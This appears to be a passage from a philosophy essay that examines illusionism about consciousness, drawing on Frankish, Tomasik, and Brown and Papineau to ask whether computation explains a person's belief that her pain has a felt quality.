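Keith Frankish developed this approach into illusionism in 2016. On his view, introspection detects real properties of brain states but misrepresents them as phenomenal. When Anna scrapes her knee, her brain goes into a state with many effects on her thoughts and behaviour. Introspection represents this state as having a simple, private feel that she can't describe, but nothing has such a feel. An illusionist therefore has to explain why Anna believes in the feel, but not how a computation could produce it.

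Brian Tomasik's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a toy example of such an explanation. The visual part of a brain sends the other parts a message reporting a dog in a park, many colours and an image that is visible all at once. The parts that control speech and memory act on the message, so the person says that she sees a unified scene. We can trace every step leading to her statement without finding any place in the brain where the scene comes together.

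The usual objection is that an illusion is itself an experience. If a straight stick looks bent in water, there is something it is like to see it that way. Searle says that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) report Chalmers's similar objection that having the impression of being in pain is already an experience.

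Illusionists reply that an illusion requires only a false representation. Frankish says that when we think we are having a greenish experience, we are merely misrepresenting ourselves as having one. Suppose a laptop with a faulty chip displays "in order" above the row 1, 3, 2, 4. The display is wrong about the row, but the laptop need not experience anything. In the same way, an unconscious system could represent itself as conscious. Paul Churchland answers a similar objection, that nobody can deny that there are beliefs without believing the denial. He compares it to an argument he takes from Patricia Churchland, in which a vitalist says that anyone who denies vital spirit must have none, and so must be dead.

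The reply shows that illusionism isn't self-contradictory, but not that Anna is like the laptop. Critics of illusionism claim only that Anna's impression of pain is felt, not that all false representations are. To answer them, the illusionist has to give a reason to think that Anna's impression is only a representation.

Tomasik (2013) argues that if non-physical feelings had no effect on the physical world, physics alone would explain why people say and write that they have them. People would say the same things whether or not the feelings existed, so he concludes that what they say is not evidence for the feelings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader, objected that this explains only why a clump of atoms behaves as it does, and that it begs the question to assume that the clump is you. Tomasik replied that moving atoms explain our experiences at least as well as non-physical stuff would, and more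 simply.

Tomasik's argument works against a dualist who thinks feelings have no effects, but not against a reductive physicalist. If Anna's pain is a physical event, the explanation of why she says "that hurts" already includes it. So the argument is a better reason to be a physicalist than an illusionist. An illusionist also has to show that introspection is so wrong about pain that we should stop saying phenomenal pain exists.

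Illusionism, unlike the description of a bubble sort, depends on representation. Introspection can misrepresent a brain state only if something in the brain represents it. If what a brain state represents depends on how someone interprets it, then whether Anna is under an illusion depends on that too. Some philosophers go further and doubt that most inner states represent anything. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that explaining in natural terms how such states could have content is probably impossible. Anyone who agrees with them will find it hard to be an illusionist. So an illusionist who wants a computational explanation of Anna's belief has to say what makes some of the computation's states represent her own brain.

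Illusionists can still use computation to classify systems. Chandaria and colleagues point out that illusionists distinguish processing that comes with an impression of experience from processing that does not. When a local anaesthetic numbs Anna's knee, she no longer has the impression that it hurts. An illusionist can ask what changed in her brain and whether anything similar could happen in a machine.

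### Deciding what to call conscious

Tomasik doubts that there is one correct place to draw this line. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he compares consciousness with *élan vital*, the special force that some people once thought living things contained. We could identify it with the properties that define life, deny that it exists, or say that even atoms have a trace of it, and the biological facts would be the same. He thinks reductive physicalism, eliminativism and panpsychism, the view that everything is to some degree mental, are likewise different ways of describing the same world. He doesn't object to calling certain neural processes conscious, but he regards this as a choice of definition rather than a discovery about those processes.

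Tomasik applies this to research on animal pain. Biologists in this field treat signs such as learning to avoid an injury as evidence that an animal probably feels pain. Tomasik thinks these responses, and the processes inside the animal that produce them, are what we mean by "pain". He thinks that once we have fully described an insect's behaviour and nervous system, no yes-or-no question remains about whether it feels pain.

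He calls consciousness a fiction only in the sense that tables and nations are fictions, because people group real things under a useful word. In human brains, for example, some information reaches the processes that control speech, memory and action, and some does not.

If Tomasik is right, no fact about consciousness makes computation special, but it could still be special because of what we care about. He describes a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat. Signals of harm spread through its brain, its body releases stress hormones, it looks for a way to escape, and it forms lasting memories. He says this list makes him feel almost as much sympathy as imagining the fish's agony does. Much of the list describes what the processes do, so someone who shares his reaction has a reason to care about a computer in which similar processes occur. But someone who decided to care only about living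 tissue would not be making a factual mistake. Tomasik himself doesn't give complex computation a special status, since he thinks plants, bacteria and perhaps even simple physical operations matter a little.

He also admits that physical descriptions can mislead us about what to value. We might come to prefer brains that look complicated or beautiful, so he recommends that we keep imagining ourselves in the place of those who suffer. This is sensible but awkward for his view. If we have to imagine how the fish feels in order to care about the right processes, we are still relying on the ordinary idea of a feeling, and he has not explained how we could replace it.

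Computation keeps one advantage even if we decide what to call "conscious", because our decision doesn't change which processes make Anna say that her knee hurts.

### Whether the two sides disagree about a fact

Many physicalists see no need to deny consciousness. A posteriori physicalists hold that conscious states are physical states, and that this is a discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O. They say this is hard to believe because we recognise pain directly, using a concept that has no definitional link to neurons. On their view, nobody could work out how pain feels from a description of the brain, even though pain is a brain state.

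Brown and Papineau argue that these physicalists and the illusionists differ only about the word "conscious". If so, Quine may have been right that there is no real distinction between eliminating mental states and explaining them. Brown and Papineau point out that a useful word has to carry enough information to pick something out, but not so much that nothing fits it. Between these limits, speakers can leave the meaning open. Until recently, most people were sure that conscious states were not physical, so nobody had to decide whether being non-physical was part of what "conscious" meant. Physicalists now have to decide, and earlier usage doesn't settle the question.

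Many a posteriori physicalists agree that our concepts make consciousness seem non-physical, so one might object that they are really illusionists. Brown and Papineau reply that people can be strongly inclined to believe something about a thing, as they once were about stars and celestial spheres, without that belief being part of what the thing's name means.

Brown and Papineau also consider a world in which some people have non-physical souls and others are purely physical. They see no reason to deny that the purely physical people would be conscious if they showed every sign of having itches and pains. If only the people with souls were conscious, that would suggest that "conscious" means something non-physical, but Brown and Papineau see no reason to restrict consciousness in this way unless one has already accepted the illusionist's definition.

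There can still be practical reasons to prefer one definition. If the people who tried women as witches in Salem had learned that the women had no magical powers, they would hardly have kept calling them witches. Brown and Papineau accept that a similar argument might favour illusionism, but they think it is more sensible to get used to the idea that conscious states are physical.

The two sides do seem to disagree about introspection, since illusionists say that it misrepresents our experiences. But an a posteriori physicalist can agree that introspection makes mistakes, such as presenting a complicated brain state as simple, and still say that it is right that there is pain. The question of how many mistakes it can make before we should say that there is no pain seems to be about how we use the word "pain".

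If Brown and Papineau are right, the choice between these views does not affect what computation explains. Suppose the state Anna calls pain is a computation. A physicalist who keeps the word "pain" for that state can say that her pain is a computation, while an illusionist will say that the computation makes her believe in a feel that doesn't exist. Both would expect her to say the same things and limp in the same way. They can also agree on how to find out whether the state is a computation, by learning which changes to her brain would alter what she says and does about her knee.
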